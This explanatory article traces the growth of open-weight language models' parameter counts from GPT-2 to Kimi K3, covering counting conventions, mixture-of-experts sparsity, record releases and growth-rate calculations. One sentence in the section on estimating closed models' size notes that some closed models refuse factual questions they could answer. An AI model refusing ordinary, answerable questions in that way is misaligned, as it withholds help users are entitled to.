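# The growth of open-weight language models from billions to trillions of parameters

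## What a parameter count measures

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learns in training, and an open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. A model's size is usually measured by how many parameters it has. The largest open-weight model had 176 billion parameters in July 2022 and about 1 trillion in July 2025. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model released a year later, has 2.8 trillion. These figures depend on which numbers the developer chose to count, and a single figure can't describe both how much a model stores and how much computation it does.

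### Where the parameters sit

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often only part of a word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) describes a web collection of 16.2 billion words that became 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word. The developer fixes the vocabulary, the list of possible tokens, before training starts.

Nearly all the large models are transformers, a design in which text passes through a stack of similar blocks. First, a table called the embedding turns each token into a list of numbers. In Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, that list is 8,192 numbers long (the model's "width") and there are 80 blocks. Each block has two main parts. The attention part adds information from earlier tokens to the current one, which helps the model link a pronoun to a noun several words back. The feed-forward part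 then handles each token separately, multiplying its list of numbers by large grids of parameters. After the last block, one more grid, the output head, produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the program uses those scores to pick the next token.

Most of a language model's parameters are in its feed-forward parts, which anyone can check from the model's published dimensions. *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model (2025) by Google DeepMind engineers, does this for Llama 3 70B. Each of the model's 80 blocks has a feed-forward part with three grids of 8,192 by 28,672 parameters, for a total of about 56 billion across all blocks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also breaks down parameter counts by component, for open-weight mixture-of-experts models.

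| Part | Llama 3 70B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 56.3 billion (80%) | 114.71 billion (98%) |
| Attention | 12 billion (17%) | 0.96 billion (1%) |
| Embedding and output head | 2.1 billion (3%) | 1.16 billion (1%) |
| Total | 70.4 billion | 116.83 billion |
| Used for each token | nearly all | 5.13 billion |

### Total and active parameters

The last row of the table shows why large models need two counts. Llama 3 70B is a dense model, which uses nearly all its parameters for every token. The other, gpt-oss-120b, is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which stores many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. A model's total parameters are all those it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses to process one token. Sebastian Raschka's survey of open-model architectures lists DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese MoE model from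 December 2024, at 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active.

A model's total parameter count determines how much memory it occupies, and its active count determines how much arithmetic each token takes. In a forward pass, the computation that produces text, each active parameter in a grid multiplies one number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how the prediction error would change with each parameter and each intermediate value. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, another chapter of the same textbook, shows that this takes two more grid multiplications of the same size, or four more operations per parameter per token. Training therefore takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, and generating text takes about 2.

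Training Llama 3 70B takes 420 billion FLOP per token (6 × 70 billion parameters). Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, for a total of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating one token takes about 140 billion FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 has more than nine times as many parameters, but only 37 billion are active for each token, so it needs about 222 billion FLOP per training token and 74 billion per generated token, roughly half of what the dense Llama model needs.

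The rule is good enough for short texts, but it omits the computation attention uses to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text while the parameter count stays the same. With typical proportions, the ratio of omitted to counted computation is the text length in tokens divided by eight times the model's width. At a width of about 8,000, the two are equal at around 64,000 tokens.

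### Open weights and open source

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a release as open-weight if the developer makes the model's core parameters public. This definition covers models under any licence, even if the developer keeps the training data and code private.

An open-source model must meet more requirements than an open-weight one. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, extended the term to AI in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* (2024), which starts from the freedoms to use, study, share and modify a system. One of its aims was to counter "openwashing", the practice of calling a model open source while its licence restricts what people may do with it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases against the definition in August 2026 and found that none came with the data recipe it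 requires. This requirement is fairly lenient, since developers don't have to share the full training dataset, as Mozilla noted when it welcomed the definition.

Half of the ten most used models in Mozilla's report carry a licence that the Open Source Initiative approves, but the Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) cautions that this does not make them open-source AI. OpenAI, for instance, released gpt-oss-120b under the standard Apache 2.0 licence but described its data only in general terms. Moonshot AI wrote its own licence for Kimi K3. Fuller releases come mostly from public and non-profit groups. Mozilla mentions a Swiss consortium that published weights, data and training code, and Raschka singles out the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models for their openness about data and code, but adds that they rarely top a leaderboard.

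A downloadable model has a known size, but its developer often discloses little else about it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on how much they disclose. Developers of open models scored higher on average than developers of closed ones, but three of the most influential, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged only 30 points out of 100. Training data and training compute were among the topics that the thirteen companies disclosed least about.

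### Why closed models have no public size

Anyone who has a model's files can count its parameters, so the developer of an open-weight model reveals nothing extra by stating the number. A closed developer keeps the model on its own servers and sells access to it, so it can keep the number private. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), citing competition and the safety implications of large models. In 2025 it published the size of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to the nearest ten million parameters.

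Outsiders can only roughly estimate a closed model's size. Estimates based on the model's speed and price are uncertain by a factor of two or more because hardware and serving methods vary. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses obscure facts instead. A model can't work out the year a little-known museum opened by reasoning, so a model that answers correctly must have stored it. Identifying one year out of about 500 takes about 9 bits of information, and earlier experiments suggest that a model stores 2 to 4 bits of factual information per parameter. The number of such questions a model answers correctly therefore implies a minimum parameter count.

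Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity and calibrated the scores on 93 open-weight models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. When Li left each model out in turn and predicted its size from the rest, 72% of the predictions fell within a factor of two of the true size. For a new model, the 90% range is about a factor of three in either direction. Li's estimates suggest that several closed models are plausibly larger than the largest open-weight model of the time, and some of them refuse questions they could answer, which lowers their estimates. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, used models' recall of well-known texts and also obtained lower bounds.

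An estimate with an error of a factor of three is too coarse for tracking growth. Open-weight models took a year to grow from 1 trillion to 2.8 trillion parameters, and that increase is smaller than the error of a single estimate. A usable history of model size over these years therefore has to rely on open-weight models.

### How counts of one model differ

People counting the parameters in the same files can reach different totals. Simon Willison's *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base* reported 685 billion parameters when DeepSeek-V3 appeared without a description on Hugging Face, the main site for downloading models. DeepSeek's model card lists 671 billion for the main model and assigns the other 14 billion to a multi-token prediction module, an auxiliary block that predicts further ahead in the text. The 14 billion figure seems to include some double counting. According to DeepSeek's notes on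 the weight files, the module has 11.5 billion parameters of its own and shares an embedding and an output head, 0.9 billion each, with the main model.

Models that also accept images have a vision encoder, a separate network that converts images into a form the language model can use. The encoder adds very little to the parameter count of a trillion-parameter model. Kimi K3's encoder has 401 million parameters, about 0.014% of the total.

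Parameter counts also differ in whether they include embeddings. The input embedding is a table from which the program looks up one row per token. It takes up storage but requires almost no arithmetic, so some researchers leave it out. Raschka points to a Google model with 5.44 billion parameters by one count and 4 billion by another, and attributes the difference to the missing embeddings. Kaplan and colleagues excluded embeddings because the relation between size and prediction error looked cleaner without them. They estimated that the best model size grows with training compute to the power of 0.73, meaning that ten times the compute calls for a model about 5.4 times as large. The 2022 Chinchilla study counted all parameters and put the exponent near 0.5, which calls for a model only about 3.2 times as large.

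Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute much of that gap to how Kaplan's team counted parameters, combined with their use of small models, in which embeddings make up a large share of the total. They say differences in data and training setup probably contributed too, and they advise researchers to report total parameter counts. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) isolates the effect of counting more directly by analyzing a single set of training runs both ways. The exponent is 0.75 without embeddings and 0.56 with them, and the two fits are equally good.

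Including or excluding the embedding and output head barely changes the total parameter count of the largest models. Kimi K3's vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens and width of 7,168 imply roughly 1.1 billion parameters for the embedding and as many for the output head, together less than a tenth of one per cent of its total. The choice can still change the active count of a smaller model. OpenAI counts the output head as active but leaves out the input embedding, while DeepSeek includes both. gpt-oss-120b has 5.1 billion active parameters by OpenAI's convention and would have about 5.7 billion by DeepSeek's.

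The largest errors come from software. Hugging Face computes a parameter count from the uploaded files, and many developers now store each parameter in 4 bits, where 16 used to be common. Two 4-bit parameters fit in a byte, as a reply in the forum thread *Parameter Count & Shape Discrepancies in 4-bit vs. Higher bit LLM models* explains, so a program that counts each byte as one parameter reports half the true number. Hugging Face's page for DeepSeek's V4 series lists the base version of V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters and the finished version at 862 billion, although no parameters were removed. NVIDIA's documentation shows that the finished model stores its experts in 4 bits and everything else in 8, which fits a count slightly above half. NVIDIA (2026) gives 1.65 trillion for an August 2026 update of the same model.

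Hugging Face has shown very different parameter counts for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, a trillion-parameter model. One listing gives 1.1 trillion, but a user who had seen 171 billion on the site concluded in a discussion thread on the model's page that the developer's own description must be wrong, until someone pointed to the 4-bit storage. File size is also an unreliable guide to parameter count. Willison noted that Kimi K2 took up 1.03 terabytes and its successor K2 Thinking 594 gigabytes, though both have a trillion parameters.

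### Record size

The record size at a given date is the total parameter count of the largest competitive open-weight model released by then. Only general language models with downloadable weights qualify, and a model is competitive if it performed about as well as the best open-weight models available at its release. The count is the developer's own figure for the main model, so DeepSeek-V3 is listed at 671 billion parameters and V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion.

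The record would mean very little without the condition on performance. A short script can fill a file with ten trillion random numbers arranged as a transformer's weights, and anyone with enough storage could upload it. Someone could also copy every expert in an existing MoE model and never use the copies, which would nearly double the parameter count without changing any of the model's answers.

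Epoch AI makes a similar choice about what to include in its database. It flags a model as notable if, for example, it improved on the best result on a recognised benchmark, gathered over 1,000 citations or had more than a million monthly users. It calls a model "frontier" only if it ranked in the top five by training compute when it was released. A compute threshold would be harder to game than a judgement about performance, and it would exclude the file of random numbers. But many open-weight developers don't publish their training compute, whereas outsiders can test the performance of any model they can download. Judging by performance does leave some borderline cases, since people could disagree about whether to include a very large model that trails the leaders slightly.

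## Record sizes of open-weight models, 2019 to 2026

The record size rose from 1.5 billion parameters in November 2019 to 2.8 trillion in July 2026, a factor of nearly 1,900. It barely grew in the twenty months after BLOOM appeared in July 2022, but six models have set new records since March 2024.

### The releases

The dates below are the months in which outsiders could first get the full weights. The ratio is total parameters divided by active parameters.

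| Weights out | Model | Developer | Country | Total | Active | Ratio | New record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | US | 1.5B | 1.5B | 1 | yes |
| Feb 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | US | 20B | 20B | 1 | yes |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B | Meta | US | 175B | 175B | 1 | no, on request only |
| Jul 2022 | BLOOM | BigScience | international | 176B | 176B | 1 | yes |
| Feb 2023 | Llama 65B | Meta | US | 65B | 65B | 1 | no |
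| Jul 2023 | Llama 2 70B | Meta | US | 70B | 70B | 1 | no |
| Sep 2023 | Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute | UAE | 180B | 180B | 1 | yes |
| Mar 2024 | Grok-1 | xAI | US | 314B | about 79B | 4 | yes |
| Jul 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | US | 405B | 405B | 1 | yes |
| Dec 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | China | 671B | 37B | 18 | yes |
| Jul 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | China | 1.04T | 32.6B | 32 | yes |
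| Apr 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | China | 1.6T | 49B | 33 | yes |
| Jul 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | China | 2.8T | 104B | 27 | yes |
| Aug 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max (open version) | Alibaba | China | 2.4T | 95B | 25 | no |
| Oct 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | France | 1.05T | 49B | 21 | no |
| Nov 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | 2.8T | 104B | 27 | no, equal |

Some of the early rows need qualifying. OpenAI described GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full model for nine months, citing the risk of misuse. Google released a larger model, the 11-billion-parameter T5, shortly before the full GPT-2 came out. But T5 learned to fill gaps in text, and users normally had to train it further for each task, so it hardly counts as a general language model. Meta gave OPT-175B and the first Llama only to researchers who applied, although copies of Llama leaked within about a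 week. BLOOM, built by a large research collaboration called BigScience, was therefore the first model of its size that anyone could download. The Russian company Yandex had posted a 100-billion-parameter model three weeks before BLOOM. Including it would divide the increase in record size at BLOOM into two steps but otherwise change little.

In 2026 developers often launched a model before posting its weights. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). It posted the weights on 27 July, according to Lv's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026).

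Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max followed the same pattern. SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba debuts Qwen3.8-Max model with 2.4T parameters* (2026) reported its launch on the company's cloud service on 3 August, with the weights due the following week. Alibaba announced the weights late on 12 August, according to *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026) from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, and they are on the Hugging Face page of Qwen, Alibaba's model team. *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that the open version handles only text, while the hosted version also accepts images and has built-in tools.

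Mistral previewed Large 4 on 6 October and planned to release the weights on 27 October, according to Franzen (2026) in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. It released them two days late, on 29 October, the same day Stanciuc (2026) published *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Franzen gives 49 billion active parameters and Stanciuc gives 52 billion. The higher figure includes the embedding and output layers, according to Maier (2026) in *Le Chonk on the Scales*. Maier also gives the total as about 1.05 trillion, which Mistral rounds to 1 trillion.

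Kimi K3.1 Pro is no larger than Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a post-trained version, meaning that the company trained the existing model further on particular kinds of task. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the weights were on Hugging Face on 5 November.

No open-weight model larger than Kimi K3 appears to have come out by early December 2026. The closest in the news was a 2.7-trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company MiniMax was developing, which would fall just short of the record. Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* mentions that plan and notes that DeepSeek V4-Pro was tied for the largest Chinese model before Kimi K3. It was tied with LongCat-2.0, built by the delivery company Meituan.

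### Dense growth, a pause and sparse growth

Until 2022, developers of open models were catching up with GPT-3, a closed model with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI had finished it in 2020 and sold access to it without releasing the weights. Meta designed OPT-175B to roughly match GPT-3, and BigScience chose almost the same size for BLOOM. The record grew 117-fold in the 32 months from GPT-2 to BLOOM, or about sixfold a year, and has not grown as fast over a comparable period since. This was probably partly because Meta and BigScience were copying a size that OpenAI had already shown to work.

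Growth in the record size then almost stopped. Falcon-180B, from a government-funded institute in Abu Dhabi, was released fourteen months after BLOOM and was only 2% larger. Open models still improved a great deal in 2023, but the better ones were much smaller. Llama 65B had little more than a third of BLOOM's parameters and clearly outperformed it, because Meta had trained it on far more text.

Growth resumed in March 2024 with Grok-1, the first mixture-of-experts model to hold the record. Its developer, xAI, said a quarter of the weights are active for each token, which gives about 79 billion. Llama 3.1 405B took the record four months later and is the last dense model to hold it. DeepSeek-V3 passed it in December 2024, and every record holder since has been a sparse model from a Chinese developer.

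Companies that never held the record also increased the size of their models. Mistral released Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, in July 2024. Large 3 followed in December 2025, with 675 billion total and 41 billion active parameters (Mistral, 2025). Large 4 came out within eleven months of Large 3 and was more than 50% larger. The Chinese company Zhipu AI released a model with 355 billion parameters in July 2025 and one with 744 billion in February 2026.

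### Active parameters

Each record holder had more total parameters than the last, but the number of active parameters fell from 405 billion in Llama 3.1 405B to 37 billion in DeepSeek-V3 and about 33 billion in Kimi K2. It then rose to 49 billion in V4-Pro and 104 billion in Kimi K3.

Generating one token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, which comes to 810 billion operations for Llama 3.1 405B, 65 billion for Kimi K2 and 208 billion for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 stores seven times as many parameters as the Llama model but does about a quarter of the arithmetic per token. It stores 16 times as many parameters as BLOOM and does 41% less arithmetic per token. The record size doubled about once a year over four years, but computation per token shows no upward trend over that period.

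In the last year, however, the total grew 2.7-fold from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 and the active count grew 3.2-fold, so Kimi K3 is larger and also needs more compute per token. The ratio of total to active parameters fell from 33 in V4-Pro to 27 in Kimi K3, and is lower still in Qwen3.8-Max and Mistral Large 4.

The parts of the network that every token passes through, such as attention, make up a larger share of the active parameters in Kimi K3 than in Kimi K2. Kimi K3 uses a smaller share of its experts. According to Moonshot AI, it chooses 16 of 896 for each token, a sparsity of 56, whereas Kimi K2 chose 8 of 384, a sparsity of 48.

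### How fast the record has grown

The yearly growth factor is the nth root of the final size divided by the starting size, where n is the number of years between them. Kimi K3 is 15.9 times the size of BLOOM and came out four years later, so the record size about doubled each year (the fourth root of 15.9 is 2.0). The table below repeats the calculation for several starting points, counting time in whole months. Its last column uses the same growth but extends the period to December 2026, since nobody had broken the record by then.

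| Starting point | Months to Kimi K3 | Total growth | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth per year to Dec 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Nov 2019 | 80 | 1,867× | 3.1× | 7 months | 2.9× |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, Feb 2022 | 53 | 140× | 3.1× | 7 months | 2.8× |
| BLOOM, Jul 2022 | 48 | 15.9× | 2.0× | 12 months | 1.9× |
| Falcon-180B, Sep 2023 | 34 | 15.6× | 2.6× | 9 months | 2.3× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, Jul 2024 | 24 | 6.9× | 2.6× | 9 months | 2.2× |
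| DeepSeek-V3, Dec 2024 | 19 | 4.2× | 2.5× | 9 months | 2.0× |
| Kimi K2, Jul 2025 | 12 | 2.7× | 2.7× | 8 months | 2.0× |

The estimated growth rate depends heavily on the starting model. Measured from GPT-NeoX-20B, the record size grew by a factor of 3.1 a year. Measured from BLOOM, which came out only five months later, it grew by a factor of 2.0. The first figure includes the jump to BLOOM, which was almost nine times as large as GPT-NeoX-20B. The second includes the next fourteen months, when the record stayed nearly flat until Falcon-180B. Starting from Falcon-180B leaves out that period and raises the factor to 2.6.

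The growth rates also depend on the end point. All the rates to July 2026 end on the day of a new record. A day earlier, the largest model was V4-Pro, at 1.6 trillion parameters, and growth over the year since Kimi K2 would have been 1.5-fold instead of 2.7-fold. A one-year window with only two new records can't support much of a conclusion.

Measured up to December 2026, the record size grew by a factor of 1.9 to 2.3 a year, whether the starting point is BLOOM or any later record. These rates are probably too low, because each interval begins on the day of a new record and ends several months after one.

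A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all eight record sizes from BLOOM to Kimi K3 gives growth of about 2.1 times a year. Using all eight makes the estimate less dependent on any single model. The safest summary is that the record size has roughly doubled each year since 2022, with somewhat faster growth since 2024.

The growth of the second-largest model is a check on whether Kimi K3 is an outlier that distorts the recent rate. At the end of August 2024, the second-largest model was AI21 Labs' Jamba 1.5 Large, with 398 billion parameters. Two years later, it was Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion. This sixfold increase works out to about 2.5 times a year, close to the 2.6 times a year for the largest model.

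### Large models left out of the record

Downloadable models with more than a trillion parameters are older than the record suggests. Google researchers described Switch-C in January 2021, and Google later posted its weights. It has 2,048 experts per layer and about 1.6 trillion parameters, as many as DeepSeek V4-Pro. But Switch-C was not competitive. It uses only one expert per layer for each token, so it does very little computation for its size, and in Google's own tests it scored slightly lower on reading comprehension than a sister model with a quarter as many parameters. It was also not a general language model, because like T5 it learned to fill gaps in text and needed further training for each task.

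Meta's mixture-of-experts model from December 2021, with 1.1 trillion parameters, is harder to exclude from the record. It generates text in the ordinary way, and it beat a dense model with 6.7 billion parameters that needed the same amount of computation. Few large open models existed at the time, so it is hard to say that it was clearly worse than the best of them. This section excludes it mainly because Meta built it to study how sparse models scale, and it had little use outside research.

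Including it would make growth look much slower. Kimi K3 is only 2.5 times as large, which over 55 months is growth by a factor of about 1.2 a year. The claim that open-weight models have grown 16-fold since 2022 depends on counting only competitive models.

Differences in training make that condition seem reasonable. Meta trained its 1.1-trillion-parameter model on about 300 billion tokens, with roughly the computation per token of a 6.7-billion-parameter dense model. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, which is slightly smaller, on 15.5 trillion tokens with 32.6 billion active parameters. By the rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, Kimi K2 used about 250 times as much training compute. Developers could already build and store a trillion-parameter model in 2021, but since then the models they train well enough to rank among the best have grown larger.

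A less familiar exception is Arctic, which the American data company Snowflake released in April 2024. It has 480 billion parameters, more than Llama 3.1 405B, of which 17 billion are active. It did noticeably worse on general knowledge than Llama 3 70B, which Meta had released a week earlier, so it doesn't meet the performance standard for a record. Under a looser standard, Arctic would count and Llama 3.1 405B would never have held the record. Growth to Kimi K3 would then be 2.2 times a year, measured from Arctic, instead of 2.6 times a year, measured from Llama 3.1 405B.

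Llama 4 Behemoth, by contrast, might well have been competitive, but Meta never released it. Meta announced the model in April 2025, while still training it, with nearly 2 trillion total and 288 billion active parameters. Meta did release two smaller Llama 4 models, with 109 billion and 400 billion parameters. If Behemoth had come out that spring, the record would have grown almost fivefold in nine months and then only 1.4-fold in the fifteen months to Kimi K3. Kimi K2 and V4-Pro would not have set records.

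The record size of open-weight models can change faster than the size of the models developers are able to build, because it also depends on which models they choose to release. Alibaba had long kept its largest "Max" models closed and released smaller ones. Its open flagship of February 2026, Qwen3.5, had 397 billion parameters, and the open Qwen3.8-Max is six times as large. Much of that increase comes from Alibaba's decision to release a Max model openly. The company has since kept Qwen4-Max closed.

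### Chinese and American sizes

No American model has held the size record since DeepSeek-V3 overtook Llama 3.1 405B in December 2024. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V3 also put the best Chinese open model ahead of the best American one in quality that month, based on ratings from Arena, a site where people choose between the answers of two unnamed models. China still led when the report's data ended in January 2026.

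The difference in size between the largest Chinese open-weight model and Llama 3.1 405B, the last American record holder, widened twice during 2026. The table compares the two at the end of each month.

| End of month, 2026 | Largest Chinese model | Total | Multiple of Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Kimi K2 and K2.5 | about 1.04T | 2.6 |
| April to June | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6T | 4.0 |
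| July to November | Kimi K3 | 2.8T | 6.9 |

These multiples are upper limits on the gap, since a larger American release would reduce them. For example, NVIDIA said in December 2025 that its planned Nemotron 3 Ultra would have about 500 billion parameters. Kimi K3 is 5.6 times that size. Even with an American model of that size, the July gap would have been about twice the January gap.

The comparison does not show which country builds the largest models overall, because American companies keep their strongest models closed. Li estimates that some of those are plausibly larger than any open model. Among open-weight developers, the European company Mistral has come closer to the Chinese sizes than Meta did. Mistral Large 4 is 2.6 times as large as Llama 3.1 405B, the same lead that Chinese developers had at the start of the year.

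### What people download

Most downloads of open-weight models are of models far smaller than the record. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face from November 2023 to March 2026. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters accounted for 33.8% of all downloads, and models with fewer than 10 billion for about three quarters. The record at the end of that period, 1.04 trillion parameters, was 130 times the size of an 8-billion-parameter model, and Kimi K3 is 350 times the size of one.

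Small models also account for most of China's lead in downloads. Chinese models passed American ones in cumulative downloads in the summer of 2025 and had reached 1.15 billion by March 2026, against 723 million for American models. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total, mostly through its small versions. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models of Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI, MiniMax, Mistral, NVIDIA and OpenAI combined. China's leads in size and in downloads come from largely separate groups of models.

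Download counts exaggerate the importance of small models. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, including those from automated software tests that fetch the same small model repeatedly. A company that copies Kimi K2 to its own servers once and uses it to answer millions of questions adds only one download.

Lambert and Brand also measured how much text the most popular open models processed on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to hosted models. DeepSeek accounted for 31% of that text in January 2026 and the phone maker Xiaomi for 27%. Both owe their popularity to mixture-of-experts models with hundreds of billions of parameters. People who rent access to models evidently choose much larger ones than people who download them.

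Even among large models, the biggest are not the most downloaded relative to their size class. Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with a target based on other models in its size class. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, both with about 120 billion parameters, reached roughly 17 to 20 times their targets. DeepSeek V3.2, with 671 billion parameters, stayed well below its target.

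Many developers have barely taken part in the growth. The Allen Institute for AI released an OLMo model with 32 billion parameters in early 2025 and another of the same size that November. The largest version of Google's Gemma 2, from June 2024, had 27 billion parameters, as did the largest Gemma 3. Gemma 4, from 2026, included a 31-billion-parameter version. The largest open-weight model was 15 times the size of Google's in July 2024 and 90 times the size two years later.

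## How a mixture-of-experts model holds trillions of parameters

Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer, which replaces the ordinary feed-forward part of a transformer block, a router picks the experts for each token. Almost all the parameters left unused for a token belong to experts that the router didn't pick.

### One token through an MoE layer

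A token reaches an MoE layer as a list of numbers, 7,168 of them in Kimi K3. The router has a learned list of the same length for each expert. It multiplies the token's list by each expert's list, number by number, and adds up the products to get a raw score for that expert. A sigmoid function then converts each raw score to a score between 0 and 1. Only the experts with the k highest scores process the token, and the layer weights each of their outputs by the expert's score and adds up the results. Many models also have shared experts, which process every token.

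Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, give the full formula for Trinity Large, an American open-weight model with 400 billion total and 13 billion active parameters. In slightly simpler notation, it has three steps:

sᵢ = σ(x · eᵢ)

gᵢ = sᵢ / (the sum of sⱼ over the k chosen experts)

y = x + (the sum of all shared experts' outputs Sⱼ(x)) + (the sum of gᵢEᵢ(x) over the k chosen experts)

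Here x is the token's list of numbers as it enters the layer, and y is the list that leaves it. The router's learned list for expert i is eᵢ, the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and σ is the sigmoid. Expert i has score sᵢ and weight gᵢ. The outputs of routed expert i and shared expert j are Eᵢ(x) and Sⱼ(x), respectively.

Suppose experts A, B and C score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.55 for a token, and the layer uses the two with the highest scores. It runs A and B but not C, and divides each of their scores by the sum, 1.5, so A's output gets a weight of 0.6 and B's a weight of 0.4.

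Each MoE layer has its own experts and its own router, which chooses among them for each token. A token in Kimi K3 passes through 92 MoE layers and uses 16 of the 896 routed experts in each, or 1,472 of 82,432 in total.

Kimi K3 also compresses each token before the routed experts work on it. Li, Wang and colleagues, who wrote faster code for this layer at Alibaba, describe the process in *GC-MoE K3* (2026). The router reads all 7,168 numbers, but a grid of parameters common to the routed experts compresses the token to 3,584 numbers, and each chosen expert works on this shorter "latent" list. The layer adds up their weighted outputs, rescales the sum to a standard size and uses another grid to expand it back to 7,168 numbers. Two shared experts work on the uncompressed token, and the layer adds their outputs at the end.

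### Counting Kimi K3's parameters

These dimensions are enough to rebuild Kimi K3's parameter count by hand. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* lists them from the configuration file that comes with the weights. Each routed expert has three grids of 3,584 by 3,072 parameters:

3 × 3,584 × 3,072 ≈ 33.0 million

The 896 routed experts in each of 92 layers hold about 2.72 trillion parameters in total. Each token uses sixteen of these experts per layer. Across the 92 layers, those hold 48.6 billion parameters, less than half of the model's 104 billion active parameters.

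Attention accounts for most of the remainder. In 69 of its 93 layers, Kimi K3 uses Kimi Delta Attention, which condenses the earlier text into a fixed-size summary. Attention in each of these layers uses five large grids of 7,168 by 12,288 parameters and a few small ones, for a total of about 444 million parameters. The other 24 layers compare the current token with every earlier one. Their attention uses smaller, compressed grids, with about 232 million parameters per layer. Attention across all 93 layers has 36.2 billion parameters.

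The two shared experts work at full width, so each has 66 million parameters, twice as many as a routed expert. The table gives the full count.

| Part of Kimi K3 | Stored | Used for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 2,722.7 billion | 48.6 billion |
| Attention | 36.2 billion | 36.2 billion |
| Shared experts | 12.2 billion | 12.2 billion |
| Grids that compress and expand the token | 4.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
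| Output head | 1.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Input embedding | 1.2 billion | not counted |
| Feed-forward part of the first layer, which is dense | 0.7 billion | 0.7 billion |
| Routers | 0.6 billion | 0.6 billion |
| Total | 2,779.5 billion | 104.2 billion |

Moonshot AI gives 2.78 trillion total and 104.2 billion active parameters in its technical report, and both figures match the count here to the last published digit. The match supports the assumptions behind the count. One is that a gate in the 24 ordinary attention layers has a full-width grid, which the configuration doesn't state. A much smaller gate would lower the active count by about 2 billion. The count also leaves out the input embedding, as OpenAI does for gpt-oss-120b. Including it would give 105.4 billion active parameters, so Moonshot AI probably leaves it out too.

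The routed experts work on a compressed version of the 7,168 numbers, which is easy to overlook when estimating the model's size. If they worked on all 7,168, each expert would have 66 million parameters and the model would have about 5.5 trillion, twice its real size.

A mixture-of-experts model's total parameter count can grow much faster than its computation because the model uses only some of its experts for each token. Routed experts make up 98% of Kimi K3's parameters but only 47% of those it uses for a token. Doubling the number of experts while still choosing sixteen would add 2.7 trillion parameters to the total but only 0.6 billion, all in the larger routers, to the active count.

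### Keeping the experts in use

An expert is worth storing only if the router sends it tokens, and a router without correction tends to send most tokens to a few experts. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Jiguo Li, 2026) traces the problem to top-k selection, in which the router sends each token only to the k experts that score highest for it. An expert learns nothing from a token it doesn't process. Experts that happen to score well early in training get more tokens and improve faster, which tends to raise their scores further. The others may go untrained for a long time.

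The imbalance can be extreme. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) reports a small test model with 512 experts per layer, of which the router chose 26 for each token. Without a balancing method, the model effectively used only 28 experts, so almost every token must have gone to nearly the same set. Hundreds of experts added to the parameter count but contributed very little, and the model performed about as well as a dense one that needed the same computation.

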